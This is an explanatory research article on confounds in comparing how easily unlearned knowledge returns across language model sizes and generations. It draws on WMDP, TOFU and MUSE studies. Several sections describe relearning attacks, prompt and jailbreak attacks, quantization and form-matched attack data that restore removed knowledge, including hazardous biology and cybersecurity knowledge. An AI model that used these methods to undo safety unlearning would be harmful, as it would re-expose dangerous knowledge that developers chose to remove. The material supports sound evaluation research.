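# Confounds in comparing knowledge recovery across language model sizes and generations

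## What does it mean to compare knowledge recovery across models?

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Developers may want this because a person asks them to delete private records, a publisher objects to copied books, or some facts about pathogens or software exploits could help someone do serious harm. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending text would remove the knowledge but usually costs too much, so researchers use cheaper methods that adjust the finished model. The effects of these methods can often be reversed. Recovery is the return of the removed knowledge when someone attacks the unlearned model, and researchers now compare it between small and large models and between older and newer ones.

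Comparing knowledge recovery across models means testing whether removed knowledge comes back more easily as models grow, or as one release replaces another. Much unlearning research uses fairly small models, so the answer affects how far its results apply to larger ones. Published answers conflict. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that the unlearning method RMU loses robustness with size faster than filtering hazardous text out of the training data does, whereas in *DETER* (2026) RMU stayed close to filtering at every size. Some of that disagreement may come from the models themselves, and some from how each study set up its comparison.

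### The stages of a recovery experiment

Every such experiment starts with pretraining, in which a network adjusts its weights (also called parameters) to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. This process stores facts in the weights. Most developers then add instruction tuning, a shorter round of training on requests paired with good answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Researchers then apply unlearning, run the attack and test the model.

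Unlearning requires a forget set, which is a set of texts or questions that represent the knowledge to be removed. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) defines the ideal result as a model whose outputs are as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the forget set. It also sorts methods by whether they aim to erase the knowledge from the weights or accept that it may remain there and only try to keep it out of the answers. Researchers run recovery experiments largely because a model can get the same score on an ordinary test whether a fact has been erased or only hidden.

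Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It reverses the sign of the ordinary training objective on the forget set, so the weights change to make that text less probable instead of more probable. Ren and colleagues place it among the methods intended for true removal, but warn that it is very sensitive to its settings and can badly damage the model's general ability.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU changes a model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. It trains the model so that, on hazardous text, the activations of one layer move towards a fixed random vector, scaled up so far that later layers can make little use of the result. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on harmless text near their original values.

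The same work introduced WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Models learn the tested knowledge from whatever data their developers used in pretraining, so an experimenter who downloads two models cannot control how much of it each one learned.

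*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids that difficulty by using invented facts. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, training it a little further on this small collection, and then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, the fine-tuning should be the only source of the knowledge. Maini and colleagues also wrote the GPT-4 prompts carefully to keep "confounders" from pretraining out of the data.

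*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. It applies six criteria, including whether the model still copies passages word for word, whether it still answers questions about them, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. All of the experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, so the original results can't show how model size affects unlearning.

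The three benchmarks pose different kinds of task. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, point out that WMDP targets a broad capability, whereas TOFU and the news half of MUSE are closer to removing the influence of particular texts. They place the Harry Potter half of MUSE in between because its passages form one coherent fictional world. A trend with model size on TOFU may therefore not appear on WMDP.

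### Attacks by fine-tuning and attacks by prompting

In a relearning attack, the attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model to bring the removed knowledge back. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes two possible attackers, one who has the model's weights and one who can only fine-tune the model through a company's paid service. In one test, Hu and colleagues unlearned Harry Potter material from Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on excerpts from which they had cut every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The relearned model could again give the name Hermione Granger. They deliberately leave the answers out of the attack data because a model could learn them from that data, and the attack's success would then be little evidence of what the unlearning had left behind.

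Other attacks also alter the weights, for instance by pruning some of them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that such attacks often restored accuracy to near that of the original model. In its fine-tuning tests, a small number of samples from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not.

A prompting attack changes the text the user sends but not the model's weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasising relevant keywords in the prompt recovered much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), changing the prompt raised an unlearned Llama-2-13B's score on questions about politicians from 30.3% to 48.7%. These attacks involve no training, so unless the prompt reveals the answer, the knowledge must still have been in the model. Recovery by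 fine-tuning is weaker evidence of this, because the fine-tuning itself may have taught the model some of the facts. Fine-tuning is also the attack that matters most once a developer has published the weights, and the word "recovery" on its own refers to recovery by fine-tuning.

### Scores before and after the attack

Researchers score the model before unlearning (B), after unlearning (U) and after the attack (R). The score expected from guessing is c. The invented example below uses the same four-choice biology test for a smaller and a larger model at every stage.

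| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 47% | 66% |
| After instruction tuning (B) | 50% | 70% |
| After unlearning (U) | 30% | 30% |
| After the attack (R) | 45% | 55% |
| Expected from guessing (c) | 25% | 25% |

Instruction tuning adds a few points to each model's accuracy. Unlearning then lowers both models to 30%, five points above guessing, and the larger model's drop is twice the smaller one's. The attack raises the smaller model's accuracy by 15 points and the larger one's by 25. This increase, R − U, is the absolute gain.

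Real experiments follow the same pattern. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They unlearned the whole forget set, fine-tuned the model on 80% of it and tested on the remaining 20%. The model scored 57.6% before unlearning (B), 28.7% after unlearning (U) and 54.6% after fine-tuning (R), so the attack reversed almost all of the drop. This is strong evidence that the method failed on this model, but it doesn't show whether a model ten times as large would have done better or worse.

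The value of c is 25% for WMDP and close to zero for tests where the model must produce an exact name without options. For scores based on overlap between the model's wording and the original text, which MUSE uses, c isn't known in advance, because two unrelated passages share common words. Lee and colleagues use a model retrained without the forget set as their reference for what an unlearned model should look like.

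### Confounds, noise and mediators

The larger model in the table gained ten points more than the smaller one. Its size may be the reason, but so may any other difference between them. Hu and colleagues varied how much unlearning they applied to a single model before attacking it. When unlearning was shallow, their attack recovered the missing keywords more than 70% of the time, and recovery became harder as unlearning went further. If a researcher stopped unlearning early on a large model, perhaps for fear of damaging it, and went further on a small one, the large model would show more recovery for a reason unrelated to its size.

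A confound is a difference between the compared models, other than size or generation, that also changes measured recovery. It can come from what the developers did to the models or from what the researchers did to them afterwards. Shallow unlearning raises recovery, but it is not a confound if both models received it to the same degree, because it then cannot explain a gap between them. A difference in the models' licences is not a confound either if it has no effect on measured recovery.

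Even an ordinary choice of models can introduce confounds. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* tested Llama-2-7B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had tuned for conversation. A gap between their results can't be attributed to the newer generation alone, because instruction tuning may also contribute. Running the same unlearning algorithm on two models doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 algorithms to as many as four models and found that the same algorithm could leave a narrow change in one model and a widespread one in another.

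Random noise is a separate problem from confounding. Fine-tuning depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training examples, so a second run with a different random seed will give a somewhat different R. The usual remedy is to average over several runs, and *DETER* averages its results over three fine-tuning seeds. Averaging does not remove a confound, however. If the large model gets twice as many attack steps as the small one in every run, adding runs will make the measured difference in R more precise, but that difference will still include the effect of the extra steps.

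Some differences between models are mediators, variables through which size has its effect, rather than noise or confounds. Prior knowledge is the obvious candidate. Memorisation grows with model size, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work by Carlini and colleagues. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) shows the pattern in an unlearning experiment. Models of several sizes, trained on the same benchmark data, began unlearning with different levels of memorisation. After unlearning, their scores on the forget set were in a similar range.

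In such a case, size affects recovery through prior knowledge. A larger model retains more of the same text, and unlearning lowers its score to about that of a smaller model but may leave more knowledge for an attack to recover. This last step is an inference, since similar scores after unlearning do not prove that similar amounts of knowledge remain. If it holds, controlling for prior knowledge would remove part of the effect under study.

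### Two questions that call for different comparisons

Whether to hold prior knowledge fixed depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding which of two unlearned models to release needs to know which is safer, so the relevant measure is the score that a realistic attacker can reach. In the invented example, that score is 55% for the larger model and 45% for the smaller, so the larger model is the greater hazard on this test even if its entire lead comes from having known more at the start. Correcting for that knowledge would make the larger model look safer than it is. The comparison still requires equally strong attacks, because the gap means little if only the larger model faced a competent attacker.

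Testing whether size itself causes a difference in recovery requires a stricter design, in which the models share their training data, instruction tuning, unlearning and attack, and differ only in size. The researcher must also decide whether to hold prior knowledge equal. Letting it vary measures the total effect of size, including any effect that comes from larger models memorizing more. Holding it equal isolates the remaining effect, which is whether knowledge is easier to recover from a larger model than from a smaller one that started with the same amount. These two effects can have opposite signs. Greater size might raise total recovery because there is more to recover, while making any given fact harder to recover.

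Prior knowledge can also be a confound for one pair of models and a mediator for another. Suppose that the larger model knew more biology because its developer trained it on more biology papers. The extra knowledge is then a confound in a study of size, because a small model could have been trained on the same papers. If both models were trained on the same papers and the larger one retained more, the extra knowledge is a mediator. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, which fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology part of WMDP, and to Yi-34B, which fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. Yi-34B is almost five times as large and started more than 11 points higher. It is unknown how much of that gap is due to size, because Yi-34B also came from a different developer, which chose its own training data.

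## Did the models know the same things before unlearning?

Yi-34B knew more biology than Zephyr-7B before unlearning, and such gaps are common. Two language models from different developers or years usually differ in B because they learned from different text. A model's knowledge of a forget set depends on which subjects its pretraining corpus covers, how many tokens it was trained on, how often the relevant facts recurred and when the developer stopped collecting data. A difference in any of these can look like an effect of size or generation.

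### How pretraining data changes between generations

Many unlearning experiments use Meta's Llama models, which changed a great deal between releases. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they trained every size on 2 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a total of about 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 3.1. The dates below come from Touvron and colleagues and from two model cards, the technical summaries released with a model's weights. Meta published the Llama 3 card in April 2024 and the *Llama 3.1 8B* card that July.

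| Model | Pretraining tokens | End of pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, all sizes | 2 trillion | September 2022 |
| Llama 3 8B | over 15 trillion | March 2023 |
| Llama 3 70B | over 15 trillion | December 2023 |
| Llama 3.1, all sizes | about 15 trillion | December 2023 |

Meta's documents differ slightly on Llama 2's total, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives as 1.8 trillion tokens, but on either figure the corpus grew more than sevenfold. The corpus for Alibaba's Qwen family grew even faster. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 3 trillion tokens for Qwen1.5 and 7 trillion for Qwen2. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion for the next release, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 trillion, with the number of languages rising from 29 to 119.

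Knowledge doesn't increase in proportion to corpus size. The Qwen2 developers built a 12-trillion-token dataset by relaxing their quality threshold, but *Qwen2 Technical Report* records no significant improvement over the 7-trillion-token version. The size of a corpus also doesn't show how much of the text is relevant to a particular forget set. About half of the Llama 3 corpus was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta also reduced the share of subjects that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. The newer corpus may therefore add less material relevant to a forget set like the Harry Potter novels than its size suggests.

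Baseline scores show the same unevenness. On MMLU, a four-option exam in academic subjects, Meta reports 66.6% for Llama 3 8B, 45.7% for Llama 2 7B and 53.8% for Llama 2 13B. On TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions without options, the scores are 78.5%, 72.1% and 79.6%. Llama 3 8B is almost 13 points ahead of Llama 2 13B on MMLU but about a point behind it on TriviaQA. A researcher who used TriviaQA to confirm that the two had similar prior knowledge, and then ran the experiment on WMDP, could start with a large mismatch in what the models knew about the tested material, so the check has to use the forget set itself. Some releases barely change the baseline. Meta gives Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B the same MMLU score, 66.7%, and TriviaQA scores within a point of each other.

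How often a model is trained on a passage affects whether it can reproduce it. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) measured when generative models began to memorise their training examples. The time rose almost in proportion to the number of examples, as expected if each example needs a roughly fixed number of repeats, and a larger GPT-style model appeared to start sooner. Developers control repetition in different ways. Touvron and colleagues gave extra weight to the most factual sources. For Llama 3, Meta removed near-duplicate documents and lines that occurred more than six times in any batch of 30 million documents. Removing duplicates can leave only a few copies of a much-quoted passage even as the corpus grows, so a newer model may have been trained on that passage fewer times than its predecessor.

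Differences in cut-off date can confound a comparison between models of different sizes, even within one family. Llama 3 8B's training data ends in March 2023, months before the first news articles in MUSE, but Llama 3 70B's runs to December 2023. The larger model might therefore know some of the forget set before the experimenters train it on that material.

### Teaching every model the same invented facts

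One remedy is to use facts that no model could have seen in pretraining, such as TOFU's facts about fictitious authors. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the whole TOFU dataset, then made each model unlearn a tenth of it. They scored answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The original questions tested exact reproduction, and reworded questions tested whether the model could still recall the fact.

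Before unlearning, larger models scored higher on both exact reproduction, tested with the original questions, and paraphrased recall, tested with reworded ones. The researchers fitted each score with a power law, s = C × N^α, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent α was 0.269 for exact reproduction and 0.111 for paraphrased recall. Across the fourteenfold range from the smallest model to the largest, the fitted score therefore doubles for exact reproduction and rises by about a third for paraphrased recall. Models with equal exposure did not memorise equally, and the gap was larger on the original wording. Training the small model for longer, until it matched the large one on that wording, could still leave the two unequal on paraphrases.

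The exponents describe the total score, not the amount that fine-tuning added. Before seeing any of the biographies, the 0.5-billion-parameter model already scored 0.198 on the original questions and the 7-billion model scored 0.425. The biographies describe invented authors, so these scores are unlikely to reflect knowledge of them. A more capable model probably writes answers that share more ordinary words with the correct ones. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion model scored close to the maximum of 1, and the fitted curve puts the smallest model at about 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore added roughly 0.3 to the small model's score and more than 0.5 to the large one's, so exact memorisation seems to have grown with size even after subtracting the starting scores. The 7-billion model's near-maximum score may also hide some of the difference.

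After unlearning, the pattern with size almost vanished on the forget set. Di Gennaro and colleagues used two methods, SimNPO and their own MASC, both of which make the original answers less probable. The fitted exponents for the forget scores all lay between about −0.04 and 0.02, and the fits were poor, which suggests fluctuation rather than a clear trend. General utility, TOFU's combined score for what the model should keep, rose with size. Its exponents were 0.149 for SimNPO and 0.157 for MASC, so the largest model's fitted utility was about 50% higher than the smallest one's. Larger models therefore kept more general utility for a similar amount of apparent forgetting. Some of the similarity under MASC may come from the method itself, which stops automatically once the forgotten words no longer dominate their alternatives, but SimNPO has no such rule and gave the same result.

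The fitted scores for exact reproduction after unlearning were all roughly 0.4, which is about twice what the smallest model scored before it was trained on any of the biographies, but slightly below what the largest model scored at that stage. The small model may have kept more of the forgotten material, or it may have learned from the other 90% of TOFU how such answers are usually phrased, which would raise the overlap without any knowledge of the facts. Deciding between these explanations would require a model of each size trained on only that 90%. Di Gennaro and colleagues give such a reference for Llama-2-7B, which also scored about 0.4, but none for the four Qwen2.5 sizes.

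The study also ran no relearning attack, so it cannot show whether larger models recover more. Its only recovery test used quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits and can undo unlearning by accident. The researchers ran this test on MUSE with models of about 7 billion parameters, not across the Qwen2.5 range. When they reduced the weights to 4 bits, the verbatim score on the Harry Potter books rose from 0 to 71.3 out of 100 after unlearning with SimNPO, but stayed below 1 after unlearning with MASC. A model can evidently have a forget score of zero while most of the text is still in its weights, so the flat scores across the Qwen2.5 models are little evidence about recovery.

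Invented facts remain the best protection against differences in corpus content, but only until they enter pretraining data. TOFU appeared in 2024, after Llama 3.1's data cutoff, and later models' pretraining data may include it. Models also learn TOFU in a short round of fine-tuning on a few thousand question-answer pairs, whereas they learn the biology under study from scattered sources over trillions of tokens. The two kinds of knowledge may be stored differently, which is another reason a size trend on TOFU may not appear on WMDP.

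### Training several sizes on one corpus

For hazardous biology, researchers generally have to work with what models learned in pretraining, so the cleanest comparison is between model sizes trained on the same corpus. Llama 2 comes close because Touvron and colleagues trained all four sizes on the same data mix for the same 2 trillion tokens, although the two larger models used a different attention mechanism and half the peak learning rate.

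Models in the same release don't always share a training corpus. The two smaller Llama 1 models were trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Qwen2-0.5B was trained on a more loosely filtered 12-trillion-token dataset, while the other standard Qwen2 models used a 7-trillion-token one, so the smallest model was trained on the most text. Developers' reports give these totals, but researchers usually can't check the contents. Meta's model cards for Llama 3 and 3.1 describe the training data only as a new mix of publicly available online data, so outsiders can't count how often a given forget set appears in it.

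Even with a shared corpus, larger models tend to retain more. Touvron and colleagues searched for test questions that appeared in Llama 2's pretraining data. They called a question clean if less than 20% of its tokens lay in long matching passages, and dirty if more than 80% did. On the humanities part of MMLU, the 7B model scored 40.8% on clean questions and 56.9% on dirty ones, a difference of 16 points. The 70B model scored 62.2% and 85.8%, a difference of almost 24. The same leaked text appears to have helped the larger model more. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the difference was 13 points for the 7B model and 12 for the 70B. Dirty questions may also be easier, and Touvron and colleagues warn that the two groups need not be representative.

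When models share a training corpus, the larger model's extra knowledge is mostly a mediator, so this control suits a study of the total effect of size. But "the same training" is still ambiguous. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B were both trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is nearly 290 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and fewer than 30 for the larger. Equalizing that ratio would make the amount of text unequal. This control also can't help in comparing generations, because a new corpus is a large part of what makes a new generation. Separating the effect of the corpus from the effect of size takes a different design.

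### Scoring only what each model knew

Another control, which needs no new training, is to test each model before unlearning and measure recovery only on the questions it answered correctly. This is meant to keep facts the model never knew from counting as failures to recover. But a correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess, and lucky guesses make up a larger share of a weak model's correct answers.

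Suppose that a model knows a proportion k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score before unlearning is

B = k + (1 − k) × c,

where c is 0.25 on a four-option test. A model that knows 20% of the questions scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 40%, and half of its correct answers are guesses. One that knows 60% scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 70%, and only about 14% of its correct answers are guesses.

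On a test of 1,000 questions, the researcher would keep 400 for the weaker model, which knew 200 of the answers and guessed the other 200. For the stronger model, the researcher would keep 700, of which it knew 600 and guessed 100. If unlearning removes all of this knowledge and the attack restores all of it, the weaker model again knows its 200 facts and guesses about 50 of the other answers correctly, so it scores 250 out of 400, or 62.5%. The stronger model knows its 600 facts and guesses about 25 more answers correctly, so it scores 625 out of 700, or 89.3%. The weaker model seems to have recovered far less, even though both models recovered everything they had known.

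This is regression to the mean. Some of the questions a model answered correctly before unlearning were lucky guesses, and it is unlikely to guess them all correctly again. On the full test, the two models would have returned to 40% and 70%, their scores before unlearning. The error is smaller when the models' original scores are closer. Under the same assumptions, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which began at 63.7% and 75.3% in biology, would score 86% and 92% after complete recovery on the questions that each had answered correctly, a spurious gap of about six points in favour of the larger model.

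Asking each question several times before unlearning and keeping only those the model gets right every time removes most lucky answers. A random guess passes two rounds 1 time in 16 and three rounds 1 time in 64. The table continues the 1,000-question example, assuming that an attack restores everything and that each question is asked once afterwards.

| Rounds before unlearning | Guesses among kept questions: weaker model | Guesses among kept questions: stronger model | Score after full recovery: weaker model | Score after full recovery: stronger model |
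|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14% | 62.5% | 89.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 6% | 1% | 95.6% | 99.2% |

The spurious gap shrinks from 27 points to 12 and then to under 4. The rounds have to differ, because a model that always picks its most probable option will give the same answer to an identical prompt. Shuffling the options screens out models that tend to pick, say, the third one, and rewording the question screens out guesses that depend on a particular phrase. Partial knowledge is harder to screen out. A model that can rule out all but two options on every question will guess correctly half the time and pass three rounds one time in eight. Open-ended questions avoid most of the problem, since a random guess at a name is almost never right.

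Rewording also discards facts that a model can produce only in their original form. In the Qwen2.5 study, exact reproduction grew faster with size than paraphrased recall, so a strict filter may discard more of what a larger model had memorised. The filter leaves fewer questions for the weaker model (about 210 after three rounds, against about 610 for the stronger one), which makes the weaker model's recovery score less certain.

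The two models' lists contain different questions, and the stronger model's list probably includes more obscure facts. Keeping only the questions that both models answered correctly makes the lists identical but doesn't remove the error from guessing. If the stronger model in the example knew everything that the weaker one did, the two would share about 325 correct answers after one round. The weaker model would have known 200 of these and the stronger one 300. If both recovered all of this knowledge, they would score about 71% and 94%. A shared list also leaves out most of the facts that only the stronger model knew, so it can't be used to judge which model is safer to release.

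## What does instruction tuning change?

A test of prior knowledge measures only the knowledge a model can express in the format the test accepts. A base model, which has had no instruction tuning, may respond to a multiple-choice question by writing another question instead of choosing a letter. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in the requested format and usually to refuse some requests. It can also help a model answer questions using facts it learned from ordinary prose.

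Even during pretraining, a model can learn to retrieve facts in one task format before another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to retrieve facts through different tasks. It could do so by completing a sentence from about 70,000 training steps, by answering an open question from 85,000 and by choosing among options from 99,000. Between steps 70,000 and 99,000, a multiple-choice test would have missed facts that the model could already state.

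### Lost knowledge, refusals and unreadable answers

When an unlearned model fails a question, it may have lost the fact, it may be refusing to answer, or the scoring program may be unable to read its output. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain et al., 2025) measured how often the output is readable. Zephyr-7B, a chat model, scored 66.5% on the biology part of WMDP before unlearning. After RMU, only 40% of its answers began with a letter from A to D, and about 40% of those were correct. After ELM, another unlearning method, 90% of answers had the right format, but accuracy was only about 30%.

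Jang and colleagues gave every unreadable answer the guessing score of 25%, so the RMU model's overall score was 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 31%. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would have made it 16%, so the scoring rule alone changes U by 15 points.

Suppose the model would answer 40% of all questions correctly if it always chose a letter. A researcher who counts unreadable answers as wrong records a U of 16%. A few steps of fine-tuning on geography questions could bring every answer into the right format and raise the score to 40%, an apparent recovery of 24 points even though no biology knowledge was restored. Formatting errors probably lowered the real RMU model's score by less than this. When Jang and colleagues ignored the output and took whichever of the four letters had the highest probability, accuracy followed the ordinary score closely.

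Refusals are also easy to reverse. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, compared TOFU models trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors with models unlearned by gradient ascent or a related method, negative preference optimization (NPO). The models trained to refuse stopped giving the names sooner, but recovered almost completely within a few steps of fine-tuning, while the others recovered less. An attacker who gets a refusing model to answer gains access to names that the model had retained all along.

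Prompting attacks can help identify a refusal, because some prompts get around it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), only further training restored the knowledge in a Yi-6B model unlearned by gradient ascent. Prompt attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat refusals, did not. This is evidence against simple refusal, though a damaged model could give the same result. Fine-tuning can partly repair such damage without restoring the targeted knowledge, as Ataee and Triantafillou saw in one collapsed model.

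These faults can bias a comparison between a base model and a chat model in either direction. An attack with multiple-choice questions may teach the base model to answer with a letter, and the resulting score gain counts as recovery. If unlearning has mostly taught the chat model to refuse, a short attack can undo the refusals, and the chat model will look more fragile.

A search found no studies that unlearned and attacked both the base and the chat version of one model. The closest evidence concerns mathematics. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions fine-tuned for reasoning, whose published scores were 27 points higher on average. They then used reinforcement learning to familiarize every model with the test. They trained each model on one solved example, then on the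 test questions without their answers, rewarding the model's most common answer as if it were correct. The gap almost vanished, although versions trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead. These tests measure reasoning, so the size of the effect on factual recall could be quite different.

### Practice with test questions

Newer models have often had more practice with exam-like text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, studied 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They modelled accuracy as

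A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r,

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c_e is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, r is the guessing score, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient α gives the rate of improvement with computation, and θ gives the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams for the MMLU comparison and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The lead became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance by more than ten points. Fine-tuning only a group of older models produced a lead much like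 the original one.

Attack data can also give a model practice at taking multiple-choice tests. An older model attacked with multiple-choice questions may gain points from learning how to take the test, while a newer model that has already learned this can gain only by recovering knowledge. The older model would then seem easier to attack even if both recovered the same amount. Test practice may also help explain why Llama 3 8B scored higher than Llama 2 13B on MMLU but not on TriviaQA, which is not multiple-choice.

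Using only base models doesn't remove the problem, since all 56 models in the study were base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Qwen's developers included instruction data in pretraining and that StableLM 2's developers rewrote some pretraining text to resemble question answering. A newer "base" model may therefore be more like an older chat model than its label suggests.

Some newer models also write out long reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) warns that such models can exploit multiple-choice options. An unlearned reasoning model might score above 25% by working backwards from the options, without recalling the fact. Its reasoning can also reveal knowledge that its answer leaves out. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for these models as removing the forget set's influence from the reasoning as well as the final answer.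 *CiPO* (2026) scores the two separately, using one judging prompt to mark the answer right or wrong and another to rate from 0 to 1 how far the reasoning reveals or reconstructs the forgotten fact. A study that scored only final answers could record a fact as forgotten even though the model had stated it in its reasoning.

### The wording of the attack data

Yoon and colleagues found that attack data can restore unlearned knowledge by resembling the forgotten text in form, even when it is about something else. They made Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten TOFU authors and then tested whether it could give those authors' full names. One attack set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces and awards. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same wording as the test. To measure similarity of form, the researchers counted the single-character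 edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracted the result from 1. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the set about different authors and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

In Yoon and colleagues' table of results by number of attack steps, the model attacked with questions about the same authors never gave a forgotten name, even though those questions contained the names. The model attacked with questions about other authors gave 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. With ten authors, the drop from 80% to 70% is probably a single name. A model never trained on the ten authors scored zero after either attack, so neither set of questions could have taught it the answers.

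Unlearning seems to have mainly suppressed the standard phrasing of the answer. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the answer's opening words, up to the name, the unlearned model completed the name about 90% of the time. They then reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning with gradient ascent. After 50 steps, the attack no longer recovered any names.

Their Harry Potter experiment shows how this effect can mix with practice at answering questions. It used Llama-2-7B, a base model, and ten trivia questions. Attack data about other fictional worlds, written as similar questions and answers, produced much more recovery than passages about Harry Potter, although those passages at least partly answered five of the ten questions. Some scores exceeded the model's score before unlearning. The return of removed knowledge can't by itself explain that, so some of the gain probably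 came from teaching a base model to answer trivia.

Another experiment, on Zephyr-7B, separated the two effects better. The researchers made the model unlearn biochemistry articles, then prepared two sets of nonsense text, one imitating sentences from an article and the other imitating the test questions. Training on the imitation article restored almost all of the original performance after about 24 steps. The imitation questions restored much less, so practice with the question format explains little of the recovery in this chat model. However, the test had only five questions, and the imitation article still named the enzyme those questions were about, so its effect may not have come only from its form.

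Comparisons between models therefore require attack data that is equally close in wording to what each model unlearned. Rewriting the same facts as chat dialogues for one model and as plain text for another would change the strength of the attack.

### Raw text or multiple-choice questions

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) compared attacks using raw text with attacks using multiple-choice questions. They divided each forget set into parts, fine-tuned an unlearned Zephyr-7B on some parts and tested it on multiple-choice questions from the rest. Their method, Layered Unlearning, removes the parts in stages and deliberately retains the later parts during the early stages, so that relearning one part is less likely to restore another.

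The table shows averages of their results across all six attacks that used one part of a three-part forget set and tested another. Years is a set of questions about the dates of world events. RMU-Split is a variant of RMU that pushes each part of the forget set towards a different random vector.

| Forget set and method | R after multiple-choice attack | R after raw-text attack |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, RMU | 42.5% | 47.3% |
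| WMDP, SimNPO | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| MMLU, RMU | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Years, RMU | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| Years, RMU-Split | 54.2% | 48.2% |

Raw text was a stronger attack on RMU than multiple-choice questions were, both on WMDP and especially on MMLU. Against the layered version of RMU on WMDP, it raised accuracy by 10 points more than the questions did when the attacker relearned later parts and tested earlier ones. Raw text had no advantage against SimNPO on WMDP. On Years, it was slightly stronger against RMU but weaker against RMU-Split. Qian and colleagues suggest that raw text may realign a model's internal representations more directly, which would matter most for methods such as RMU that work by disrupting those representations.

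Raw text contains no practice in choosing answer letters, so its advantage over questions is unlikely to come from teaching the test format. But the two attacks also differed in length, with eight passes through the questions and five through the text. Every result comes from a chat model. A base model might gain more from the questions because it has more to learn about answering them, and this could change the ranking of the two attacks.

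### Controls for format and refusal

The most direct control is to run the whole experiment on both the base and chat versions of each model. The two versions share their pretraining, so any difference in recovery between them must come from instruction tuning or from how the researcher handled them. If a newer generation shows more recovery than an older one in both versions, a difference in chat tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. The control is weaker for recent families that include instruction data in pretraining, because their base models have already been trained on some of it.

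Another control is to fine-tune the unlearned model on unrelated questions in the same format as the test. Suppose a base model scores 12% after unlearning, 30% after this format training and 50% after the real attack, while a chat model scores 28%, 30% and 50%. Measured from the score after unlearning, the base model gains 38 points and the chat model gains 22, but both score 20 points higher after the attack than after format training. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) includes a related test of whether forgotten knowledge returns after fine-tuning on data the model was meant to keep.

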